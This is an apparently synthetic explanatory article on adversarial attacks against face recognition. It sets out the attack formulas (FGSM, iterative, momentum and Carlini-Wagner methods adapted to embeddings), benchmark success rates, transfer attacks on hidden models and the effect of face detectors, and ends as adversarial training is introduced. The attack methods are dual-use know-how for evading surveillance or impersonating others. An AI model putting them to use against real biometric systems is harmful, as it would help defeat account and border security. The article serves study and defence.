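# Adversarial perturbations against face recognition, and how well defences trained on limited data hold up

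## How does face recognition decide, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

Face recognition automatically compares photographs of faces, either to identify a person or to check whether two photographs show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, banks use it to approve payments, and border gates use it to compare travellers with their passport photographs. Modern systems are deep neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on large collections of labelled photographs. They have become very accurate on ordinary pictures. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, by Grother, Ngan and Watson, presents results from public tests of commercial products run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At a setting that would accept only one in a million pairs showing different people, one vendor's algorithms wrongly rejected 28% of pairs showing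 the same person in 2017 and under 0.2% in 2023.

Tests of this kind use photographs that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make the model give a wrong answer. It can work even when the image looks unchanged to a person. Most of the many proposed defences have to learn from examples of faces, attacks, or both. Public face collections are small compared with those of the largest companies, so it matters whether a defence trained on limited data still works on new faces and against new attacks and attackers who know the defence.

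### From photograph to embedding

A recognition system begins with a detector, usually a separate small neural network, which finds the face and draws a box around it. The software then aligns the face by locating landmarks such as the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, and rotating and scaling the picture until they sit in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that Google's FaceNet model scored 98.87% on a standard benchmark with a fixed centre crop and 99.63% with extra alignment. The system then resizes the face, commonly to 112 × 112 pixels. At that size, an image with three colour channels consists of 37,632 numbers, each a brightness level from 0 to 255.

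The recognition network turns those numbers into a much shorter list called an embedding, which biometrics engineers also call a template or a feature vector. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used model whose embeddings have 512 numbers. Every embedding is scaled to length one, so each face becomes a point on a sphere in 512 dimensions. At enrolment the system stores the embedding of a reference photograph. Later it computes the embedding of a new photograph and measures the distance or angle between the two.

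ArcFace learns to produce these embeddings by way of a different task, naming the person in a training photograph. During training the network carries an extra layer that holds one direction on the sphere for each person in the training set. Write $\theta_j$ for the angle between a photograph's embedding and person $j$'s direction, and $y$ for the person actually shown. Training reduces the loss

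$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

averaged over photographs. The constant $s$ is a fixed scale, set to 64. The margin $m$, 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees, is a handicap on the correct answer, and the network can only overcome it by packing one person's photographs tightly together and spreading different people apart. When training ends, Deng and colleagues discard the extra layer. Its directions belong to the people in the training set, and the people at the border gate are mostly somebody else.

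### The verification rule

Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, state the decision as

$$C(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|^2<\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where 1 means "same person". To get the squared distance, subtract one embedding from the other number by number, square the differences and add them up. Many systems use cosine similarity instead, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ of length one the choice makes no difference, because

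$$\|a-b\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-2\,a\cdot b=2-2\cos\theta.$$

A distance threshold $\delta_d$ therefore corresponds to a similarity threshold $\delta_c$ through $\delta_d = 2-2\delta_c$. For the public ArcFace model, Yang and colleagues use a squared distance of 1.432, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.284, or an angle of about 73 degrees. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in 512 dimensions nearly always lie within a few degrees of 90.

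This cut-off, called the match threshold, is the similarity above which the system treats two images as the same person. Each threshold applies to only one model. Across the fifteen openly described models in *RobFR*, the equivalent cosine thresholds range from about 0.16 to 0.46. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores cannot be read as probabilities, so a score of 0.46 does not mean a 46% chance of a match.

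### People absent from training

Verification compares one photograph with another. Identification compares a photograph with everyone in an enrolled gallery and returns the best candidates, if any. Identification is harder because, when the person is not in the gallery, the algorithm has to give every entry a low score, and a large gallery offers many chances for a mistake. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) found that plain cosine similarity performed well when everyone searched for was in the gallery, but poorly when the test included people who were not. Yang and colleagues chose verification for their benchmark because it has a standard test protocol, so their results are a useful guide to unlocking a phone or checking a passport at a gate, but a weaker guide to watch-list cameras.

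Günther and colleagues use "open-set" for the case where the person in front of the camera may not be enrolled. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) uses it for the case where the people in the test were absent from the training data, which is the sense that matters for robustness. A closed-set model chooses from a fixed list of people it was trained on, whereas open-set recognition relies only on distances between photographs. Ideally, according to Liu and colleagues, the largest distance between two photographs of one person should be smaller than the smallest distance between photographs of two different people.

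Much of the research on adversarial defences comes from ordinary image classification, where the test images are new but belong to categories the model saw in training. A model trained on thousands of cat pictures can learn to keep a perturbed cat picture within the boundary of the "cat" category. The traveller at the gate was not in the training data, so the model has learned no such boundary for that person. The defence must still keep a perturbed photograph close to the traveller's other photographs and far from everyone else's. Robustness measured on the training identities is therefore weak evidence of robustness on new ones. The number of people in the training set may also matter as much as the number of images, which a classification benchmark with ten fixed categories cannot test.

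### Counting errors

Suppose a tester has ten pairs of photographs that each show one person and ten pairs that show two different people, and the model returns these cosine similarities:

| Pairs | Similarities |
|---|---|
| Same person | 0.82, 0.74, 0.69, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.44, 0.39, 0.33, 0.21 |
| Different people | 0.41, 0.30, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11, 0.08, 0.03, −0.02, −0.06 |

The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above it. With the threshold at 0.28, one same-person pair fails (10%) and two different-person pairs pass (20%). At 0.45, no different-person pairs pass, but four same-person pairs fail. The two rates are equal at 0.32, where one pair of each kind is misclassified, and their shared value, 10%, is called the equal error rate.

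The equal error rate is a convenient single number, but NIST dropped it from its iris recognition tests because the thresholds that produce it are typically far from those used in practice, according to NIST's *IREX 10* page. For unlocking a phone, NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* suggests a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked pairs on which the system gives the answer the attacker wants. With the threshold still at 0.32, an attacker alters one photograph in each of the ten same-person pairs. If seven pairs now score below 0.32, the attack success rate is 70%. One of those seven, the pair at 0.21, had already failed before the attack. The formula in *RobFR* counts such pairs too, so the fair comparison is with the 10% that failed without an attack. If the attacker also alters one photograph in each different-person pair and four of those pairs reach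 the threshold, the success rate for them is 40%. Clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, was 18 out of 20, or 90%. Robust accuracy, measured on images perturbed by a stated attack within a stated limit, is 9 out of 20, or 45%.

All these attack figures depend on the threshold. A stricter threshold makes it harder to pass as someone else and easier to avoid being matched. Yang and colleagues tuned their thresholds for best accuracy on a benchmark with only 3,000 different-person pairs, so the lowest nonzero false match rate it can measure is 1 in 3,000. A bank that tolerates far fewer false matches would need a stricter threshold, so impersonation should be harder and evasion easier than in the published results.

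### The attacker

Three things define an attacker: a goal, some knowledge and a budget.

Dodging, which some papers call evasion or obfuscation, stops a person from being matched to their own photograph, for instance to get past surveillance. Impersonation makes one person match another, for instance to get into the other's account. Under the rule above, a dodger starts with two images of one person and needs $C=0$, while an impersonator starts with images of two people and needs $C=1$. Dodging is generally easier. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, say this is because any wrong answer works for a dodger, whereas an impersonator has to land near one particular embedding.

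In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its gradients, which measure how the output changes with small changes to each pixel value. Outsiders rarely have this access, since companies seldom publish the models they sell. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the perturbation on a substitute model and uses it on a target whose internals are hidden. White-box tests are still worth running on a commercial system, because the model may not stay secret and testing with a weaker attack can make it look safer than it is.

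An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in place. A white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive, because the attacker might know every parameter of the recognition network but not know that a filter cleans images before they reach it. A filter that stops this attacker may not stop one who has planned for it.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed. Researchers measure the change with a norm, a rule that combines the pixel differences into one number. For example, a greyscale image might have four pixels with brightness values 120, 200, 64 and 31. Adding 8 to two of them and subtracting 8 from the other two gives 128, 192, 72 and 23. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is the largest single difference, 8. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, $\sqrt{4\times 8^2}=16$. Changing only the first pixel, from 120 to 136, also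 gives an ℓ2 norm of 16, but the ℓ∞ norm doubles to 16. Both changes fit within an ℓ2 budget of 16, but only the fainter one, spread over the whole image, fits within an ℓ∞ budget of 8.

A common ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. A 112 × 112 colour face has 37,632 values, and changing them all by 8 gives an ℓ2 norm of roughly 1,550. Many papers rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, where the same perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, so readers need to know the scale to interpret a budget.

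Such budgets describe digital tampering with an image file and do not cover a printed mask, a video replayed to the camera or a face swap. Patterned spectacle frames, which attackers have used to fool recognition systems, change a small patch of the face by far more than a tight ℓ∞ budget allows, so a model that is robust within ε = 8 can still fail against them.

### The face collections behind the numbers

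Four datasets recur in this research. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the usual test set, holds 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, only 1,680 of whom appear more than once. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007), by Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, splits the data so that nobody in a training set appears in the matching test set, which makes it open-set by design. LFW is still public, but its makers' page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, warns that it is too small and unrepresentative to vet a commercial product.

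CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, and according to MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page it is available for non-commercial research only. CASIA-WebFace, a common training set, has 494,414 images of 10,575 people, and Kilany and Mahfouz list it as public.

*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports that Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M from its website in June 2019, saying that the research challenge was over. Copies and derivatives stayed in circulation, and *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites an audit that found researchers still using withdrawn datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M, in published work. Deng and colleagues trained ArcFace on MS1MV2, a cleaned version with 5.8 million images of 85,000 people.

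Google trained FaceNet on 200 million private images of 8 million people, about 400 times as many images as the half million in CASIA-WebFace. SphereFace, trained on CASIA-WebFace alone, still scores almost as well on LFW, with 99.42% against FaceNet's 99.63% in Kilany and Mahfouz's comparison. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, but half a million images are evidently enough for high clean accuracy on LFW.

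## How do changes too small to notice break a face match?

### Why small changes add up

A face match depends on one number, the similarity between two embeddings, and each of the 37,632 values in a 112 × 112 colour photograph can influence it. An attacker limited to slight changes in each value can still change all of them at once, each in the direction that moves the similarity the way the attacker wants.

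Small pixel changes add up quickly in a linear score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $s=\sum_i w_i x_i$, and the weights follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker adds one brightness level wherever the weight is positive and subtracts one wherever it is negative. Each change raises the score by $|w_i|$. The average of $|w_i|$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$, so with $n$ pixel values the score rises by about $0.80\,n\sigma$.

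Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each one-level change. Most of the pushes cancel, and the typical shift, measured as a root mean square, is only $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{n\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}\approx 155 \quad\text{for } n=37{,}632.$$

Both altered images differ from the original by exactly one level at every value, and a person can't see the change in either. Ordinary camera noise behaves roughly like the coin tosses, so it seldom breaks a match. The ratio grows with the square root of $n$, so an image twice as tall and twice as wide would have a ratio of about 310.

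For very small changes to a given photograph, a deep network behaves much like a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. The figure of 155 is only a rough guide, though. A network's gradient tends to concentrate on certain parts of the face, and if only a quarter of the values had any influence, the ratio would fall by half. The gradient also changes as the image changes, so a direction that works well at the start may work badly after a change of just one level. Cosine similarity also can't go above 1 or below −1, so the effect must eventually level off.

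### Attacks on embeddings

The standard attacks come from image classification, where the attacker raises the score of a wrong label. A verification system has no labels for the people it compares. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the attacks around the squared distance between two embeddings,

$$D(x,x^r)=\|f(x)-f(x^r)\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the photograph the attacker alters and $x^r$ is the reference photograph it will meet. A dodger looks for the image within the budget ε that makes this distance as large as possible. An impersonator uses another person's photograph as $x^r$ and makes the distance as small as possible.

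Both need the gradient of $D$. Let $J$ be the table of 512 rows and 37,632 columns that records how strongly each number in the embedding responds to each pixel value. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x D = 2J^{\top}\big(f(x)-f(x^r)\big).$$

One backward pass through the network, the same operation developers use in training, computes this gradient without writing out the table. The gradient is zero when the two photographs are identical, so a dodger who has only one photograph must first add a little random noise to it.

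The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. For a small change $\delta$, the distance is approximately $D(x)+\nabla_x D\cdot\delta$. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the best choice is to move every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient:

$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x D(x,x^r)).$$

For example, four greyscale pixels might have brightness 120, 200, 64 and 31, and the gradient of the distance might have entries 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.04. If each pixel can change by at most 2, the attack changes them to 122, 198, 66 and 29, and the predicted rise in distance is 2 × (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04) = 0.20. An impersonator subtracts the step instead of adding it. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step is proportional to the gradient itself, so the pixels with the most influence change the most.

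The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x D(x_t,x^r))\big).$$

The clip operation resets any value more than ε from the original to the nearest limit. Yang and colleagues used 20 steps with a step size $\alpha$ of 1.5ε/20. With a budget of 8 levels, each step moves a value by 0.6 of a level, which leaves enough steps to reverse an early mistake. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure but usually starts from a random point within the budget. Yang and colleagues ran only BIM because the two perform similarly.

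The momentum method keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla_x D(x_t,x^r)}{\|\nabla_x D(x_t,x^r)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts them all on the same scale. The benchmark sets $\mu=1$, so early gradients count as much as late ones. Combining the gradients is meant to give a direction that depends less on the peculiarities of one model, which helps an attacker use the result against another.

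Carlini and Wagner's method looks for the smallest change that works. Their original version uses class scores, which face models do not produce, so Yang and colleagues replaced the scores with the distance and the match threshold $\delta$. For dodging, the attacker solves

$$x^{adv}=\arg\min_{x'}\Big\{\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\big(\delta-D(x',x^r),\,0\big)\Big\}.$$

The second term is a penalty that applies while the pair still matches. With ArcFace's threshold of 1.432, a pair at distance 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.532$c$. At distance 1.5 the penalty is zero, and only shrinking the change improves the result further. The attacker tries different values of $c$ to find the best balance between the two terms.

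### The undefended baseline

Yang and colleagues ran these attacks on fifteen ordinarily trained models, with full access to each. They used the standard LFW test of 3,000 same-person and 3,000 different-person pairs. For every pair, they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. They reported the median, so half the pairs needed that budget or less. The table shows ten of the models. Those with names ending in "-IR" all use the IResNet50 network design but were trained differently.

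| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM, dodging | BIM, dodging | BIM, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 1.75 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| MobileFace | 99.5% | 1.98 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 2.02 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7% | 2.64 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Softmax-IR | 99.6% | 2.36 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
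| AM-IR | 99.2% | 1.67 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| CosFace-IR | 99.7% | 2.45 | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| ArcFace-IR | 99.7% | 2.39 | 1.72 | 1.25 |

*Median smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation, in brightness levels out of 255.*

Dodging ArcFace took a change of 1.53 brightness levels, about 0.6% of the range and less than a fifth of the common budget of 8. BIM fooled all fifteen models with changes of less than 2 levels, for either goal. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so an attacker would change most values by one or two. Fooling models trained on perturbed images took around ten levels in the same benchmark.

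The gap between FGSM and BIM measures how far these networks are from linear. If the gradient were constant, one large step would be the best attack and recomputing the gradient would gain nothing. But FGSM, which takes one step, needed a 29% larger change than the iterative BIM to dodge ArcFace, and a 66% larger one to dodge ResNet50. Adding momentum gave no advantage when the attacker knew the model; with it, the median change needed to dodge ArcFace was 1.62 levels. Under the ℓ2 norm, Carlini and Wagner's method was the strongest, dodging ArcFace with a root-mean-square change of 0.79 levels per value, against 0.83 for BIM and 1.09 for FGSM.

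Yang and colleagues concluded that the most accurate models were not substantially more robust. Among three models with the same clean accuracy of 99.5%, the median perturbation for impersonation was 0.77 levels on ShuffleNetV1, 0.94 on MobileFace and 1.20 on ArcFace. Across all fifteen models, though, their figures give a correlation of about 0.7 between clean accuracy and the smallest dodging perturbation, and about 0.3 for impersonation. More accurate models were somewhat harder to dodge, but only by a fraction of a level. This is not surprising, because losses like ArcFace's separate people in the training photographs but put no direct limit on how an embedding reacts to pixel patterns that no camera would produce.

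The benchmark's other main conclusion is that architecture, the layout of the network's layers, mattered more for robustness than the loss function. Eight of the models share the CosFace loss and five share the IResNet50 design, so each factor can be varied while the other is held roughly constant. The BIM median for dodging varied more across architectures (1.17 to 1.78 levels) than across losses (1.41 to 1.78), which fits the conclusion. For impersonation, however, it varied less across architectures (0.77 to 1.09 levels) than across losses (0.92 to 1.41).

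Even the dodging result needs some caution. AM-IR and CosFace-IR have the same architecture and, according to Yang and colleagues' list of formulas, the same form of loss. But their dodging medians differ by 0.37 levels, as much as the whole spread between losses, so other details of training must matter too. Larger networks, which Yang and colleagues recommend, were not always harder to dodge. In their benchmark, ResNet50 beat the small MobileNet and ShuffleNet models, but SphereFace, with 28 million parameters, was easier to dodge than MobileFace, with 1.2 million.

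### White-box tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests give similar results. For a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) attacked a complete verification pipeline built from freely available parts. The MTCNN detector found and aligned the faces, and an Inception-ResNet network pretrained on the VGGFace2 face collection produced the embeddings. Mahmoudifar set the match threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.227, where the rates of false matches and false rejections were equal on a separate set of people. On unaltered photographs of 76 test identities, the system was right 91.7% of the time.

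Mahmoudifar attacked 200 same-person and 200 different-person pairs that the system had classified correctly, so none of the failures below existed beforehand. The attack changed only one photograph in each pair. The thesis gives its budgets on a scale from −1 to 1, and the table converts them to brightness levels.

| Budget (levels of 255) | FGSM, dodging | PGD, dodging | FGSM, impersonation | PGD, impersonation |
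|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 16.5% | 29.0% | 32.5% |
| 0.8 | 22.5% | 27.5% | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| 1.0 | 31.5% | 39.0% | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.3 | 39.5% | 49.5% | 72.0% | 82.5% |

A change of about 1.3 levels made the system accept 82.5% of the different-person pairs and reject 49.5% of the same-person pairs. A stronger attack would probably succeed more often. Mahmoudifar's PGD took seven steps, each one seventh of the budget, so a pixel value that moved the wrong way even once could no longer reach the limit.

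Impersonation was easier than dodging here, as it was on every model in the 2020 benchmark except FaceNet, although dodging is usually considered easier. In verification, both attacks must move the similarity score across the same threshold, so the starting distance matters. Before the attack, Mahmoudifar's same-person pairs had an average similarity of 0.61, and the different-person pairs averaged −0.01. With a threshold of 0.227, a dodger had to lower the average pair's similarity by 0.38, while an impersonator had to raise it by only 0.24.

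A comparison with the benchmark's FaceNet model, which also has an Inception-ResNet design, supports this. Its threshold is stricter, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.42, and the median perturbation was 1.17 levels for dodging and 1.31 for impersonation. In the Turku test, half the attempts succeeded at about 1.3 levels for dodging and 0.7 for impersonation. The two models also differ in training data and image size, so the threshold is unlikely to explain the whole difference. AM-IR has the strictest threshold of the fifteen models, at 0.46, yet impersonation was still easier than dodging against it.

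At larger budgets, white-box attacks on undefended models almost never fail. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (Li and Shao, 2025) reports 100% success for the momentum method against FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, for both dodging and impersonation. These models date from 2015 to 2018, so the result is weak evidence about the newest commercial systems. Because white-box success rates at large budgets can't distinguish one undefended model from another, the size of the smallest successful perturbation is a more informative measure.

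### When the model is hidden

A transfer attack works only if the hidden target reacts to a perturbation similarly to the substitute model. With a linear score, a little similarity is enough. Suppose the two models' gradients have the same sign at a share $q$ of the pixel values, and the disagreements fall at random. A perturbation ideal for the substitute then has $2q-1$ times the worst-case effect on the target. If the signs agree at 55% of the values, compared with 50% by chance, the perturbation has a tenth of the worst-case effect, which is still about 15 times the effect of random noise.

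Face models have good reasons to agree at least that much, since developers train them for the same task, often with similar losses and overlapping collections of photographs. Li and Shao measured how well the momentum attack transfers between four of them:

| Substitute model | FaceNet | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100 / 100 | 70 / 45 | 62 / 40 | 45 / 24 |
| SphereFace | 63 / 28 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 81 | 62 / 48 |
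| CosFace | 62 / 30 | 92 / 74 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 50 |
| ArcFace | 62 / 30 | 82 / 67 | 79 / 63 | 100 / 100 |

*Attack success rate in per cent, dodging / impersonation. Columns are the target models.*

Dodging is easier than impersonation in every transfer between different models. An attacker who can't see the target model's gradients can only make an imprecise perturbation, which is more likely to move a face's embedding away from its original position than towards one particular person's.

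Perturbations transfer best between SphereFace and CosFace. The public versions of these two models, which Yang and colleagues also tested, share a network design. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern across their fifteen models, with a budget of 8 levels and 100 steps. Perturbations transferred well within a family of architectures and between models trained with similar angular losses. Those computed on FaceNet, which has a different architecture and a loss based on straight-line distance, transferred worst. Perturbations computed on other models worked well against the small MobileNet and ShuffleNet models.

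In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper divide, though they measured it indirectly. They attacked a system that replaces the faces in a video with synthetic ones and relies on an ArcFace model to keep the new face different from the old. If the attack misleads that model, the real identity can survive in the output. Without an attack, recognition models set to allow one false match in a thousand matched 0.2% of the outputs to the original person. Attacks computed on ArcFace itself raised the rate to 20.1%, and attacks computed on CosFace raised it to 8.5%. Attacks computed on FaceNet reached only 1.7%, no better than the 1.8% from a network trained to recognise everyday objects. These rates are averages over several kinds of attack, including artificial snow and fog, so the ranking of the models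 is more informative than the exact rates. Whether the attacker optimised cosine or straight-line distance made almost no difference, which suggests that success depends on the model used to compute the attack, not the distance formula.

One explanation for failed transfers is that models rely on different parts of a face. Yang and colleagues used heat maps to compare the image regions that most influenced each model, and found that these regions differ more among leading face models than among ordinary image classifiers. Li and Shao reached a similar conclusion from gradients inside the networks. A perturbation tuned to one model mostly disrupts the features that model depends on, so a target model that depends on other features can still recognise the person. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) attributes many of these failures to difficult faces, around which two models arrange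 their embeddings differently.

Attackers can compensate by spreading the perturbation over more of the face. Yang and colleagues blanked out four small squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks at every step, which forces the attack to use the remaining regions. Li and Shao instead added up the gradients from many successive steps of a momentum attack, because the regions that matter shift as the image changes. When the attacks were built on FaceNet and tested against ArcFace, blanking raised dodging success only from 45% to 46%, while Li and Shao's method raised it to 53%. Combining their method with random changes to the input at each step raised it to 68%.

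Using many substitutes gives a larger gain. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, start with one public model and retrain it on a public face collection, once from its published parameters and once from random ones. They save copies during training and compute one perturbation against all of them. A further stage adds small changes inside the networks to counteract the perturbation, so that only one with a strong effect succeeds. The table shows impersonation results on LFW. The perturbation budget is 10 levels, and the threshold for each target admits one false match in a thousand. IRSE50 and IR152 are residual networks, the most common type of face recogniser, and MobileFace is a small network suited to phones.

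| Substitute | Target | Plain iterative attack | Many retrained substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace | IRSE50 | 73.4% | 98.2% |
| MobileFace | IR152 | 5.3% | 67.7% |
| MobileFace | FaceNet | 7.5% | 90.8% |
| IR152 | IRSE50 | 29.0% | 99.4% |
| IR152 | MobileFace | 5.6% | 96.4% |
| IR152 | FaceNet | 9.3% | 90.3% |
| FaceNet | IRSE50 | 12.5% | 65.0% |
| FaceNet | IR152 | 7.8% | 42.6% |
| FaceNet | MobileFace | 5.4% | 56.9% |

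The plain attack from MobileFace rarely fooled IR152 or FaceNet, but the improved attack succeeded in most cases without access to either model. For IR152, retraining alone raised the success rate from 5.3% to 35.9%, and the further stage produced the rest of the increase. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a weak attack, and keeping a model secret offers less protection than a single test suggests. FaceNet was still the poorest substitute with the improved method, as in the earlier results.

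Wang, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Adv-CPG*, compared attacks on the same four models at a looser threshold, meant to admit 1% of different-person pairs, and also counted the pairs that matched without any attack. Their own method generates new portraits with visible changes, but the comparison includes the standard noise attacks. For each target, the other three models served as substitutes. The results for impersonation on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, were:

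| Target | Cosine threshold | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 4.6% | 12.1% | 41.9% | 46.5% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 5.7% | 45.8% | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 19.6% | 27.1% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 13.3% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 58.9% |

MobileFace accepted 13.3% of the unaltered different-person pairs, although its threshold should have let through about 1%. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which tests the same four models in a similar way, reports almost the same figure, 13.6%. The thresholds evidently do not transfer to these pairs, and the attack raised MobileFace's match rate by closer to 45 percentage points than 59. FGSM had almost no effect on FaceNet, since 1.1% of the pairs matched without it.

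### Detection, cropping and resizing

Many of these experiments, including the 2020 benchmark and the Turku thesis, alter the face after the software has detected, cropped and aligned it. Someone who uploads a photograph to a real system can only alter it before these steps. The system runs its own detector, which may draw the box around the face in a different place. The perturbation then reaches the recognition network shifted and stretched, and no longer lines up with the pixels for which the attacker computed it.

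Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, isolated this effect by using the same ArcFace model on both sides and varying only the steps before it. They took 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of 300 people, seven face detectors, and a separate threshold for each setup that admitted 5% of false matches. The table gives the success of the momentum attack at dodging, for some of the detectors:

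| Attacker's detector | Target: MTCNN | Target: OpenCV | Target: Dlib | Target: RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 69% | 97% | 98% |
| OpenCV | 93% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Dlib | 64% | 32% | 100% | 59% |
| RetinaFace | 99% | 68% | 97% | 100% |
| CenterFace | 67% | 31% | 88% | 62% |

When the perturbation was computed with the same face detector that the target system used, all three attacks in the study succeeded at least 99% of the time. With mismatched detectors, success fell as low as 22%, when an attack called LowKey was computed with CenterFace or MediaPipe and tested on a system that used OpenCV. MTCNN and RetinaFace crop faces in much the same way, and perturbations computed with one worked almost as well on a system that used the other. But overlap between the crops explains only part of the pattern. For perturbations computed with CenterFace, it accounted for about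 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

These dodging attacks might lose less of their success at a threshold stricter than 5%, such as a bank or border agency would choose. The size of the perturbations is also uncertain. Croft and colleagues give budgets of 8 or 12 levels, but report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (a standard measure of how closely two images agree) of 12.5 decibels. Changes of at most 12 levels can't push that ratio below about 26 decibels, and 12.5 corresponds to a typical error of around 60 levels. The comparison between detectors is still useful, but the absolute success rates may come from much larger changes than the stated budgets allow.

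The method of resizing made little difference. Croft and colleagues tried four common ways of shrinking the face to the network's input size, pairing each method used by the attacker with each used by the target. After the LowKey attack, the cosine similarity between the altered photograph and the original was between −0.45 and −0.59 for every pairing. The momentum attack had one exception, which they leave out of their general conclusion. When the attacker computed it with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest, the similarity remained between 0.87 and 0.99, so the attack barely worked even when the target resized images in the same way.

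A perturbation can also disturb the face detector. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on photographs they had altered using MTCNN, the new face box overlapped the old one by 93% or 94%. That small shift weakened both attacks, raising the average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30 for LowKey and from −0.16 to 0 for the momentum attack. Tests that alter a ready-made crop therefore overstate the effect the same perturbation would have in a full photograph, even when the attacker knows every component of the system.

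An attacker can prepare for an unknown detector in much the same way as for an unknown model. Croft and colleagues averaged the attack over five crops from different detectors and four random resizings at each step. Against a system using OpenCV, LowKey's success rate rose from 66% to 90% and the momentum attack's from 69% to 89%.

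## How does adversarial training protect a face recogniser, and what does it cost?

An attack is less reliable when the attacker doesn't know the model or the face detector, but the recognition network is still just as sensitive to small changes in the image. Adversarial training tries to reduce that sensitivity. Developers train the network on perturbed images and recompute the perturbations against it as it learns.

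### The min-max objective

Yang and colleagues write the goal for face recognition as

$$\min_{\omega,W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\omega(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i,\,W\big).$$

Here $\omega$ is the network's weights, $x_i$ is a training photograph, $y_i$ is the person it shows and $\eta_i$ is the perturbation. $W$ is the extra layer that holds one direction for each person in the training set, and $L$ is the loss for identifying the person. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation within the budget ε that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training.

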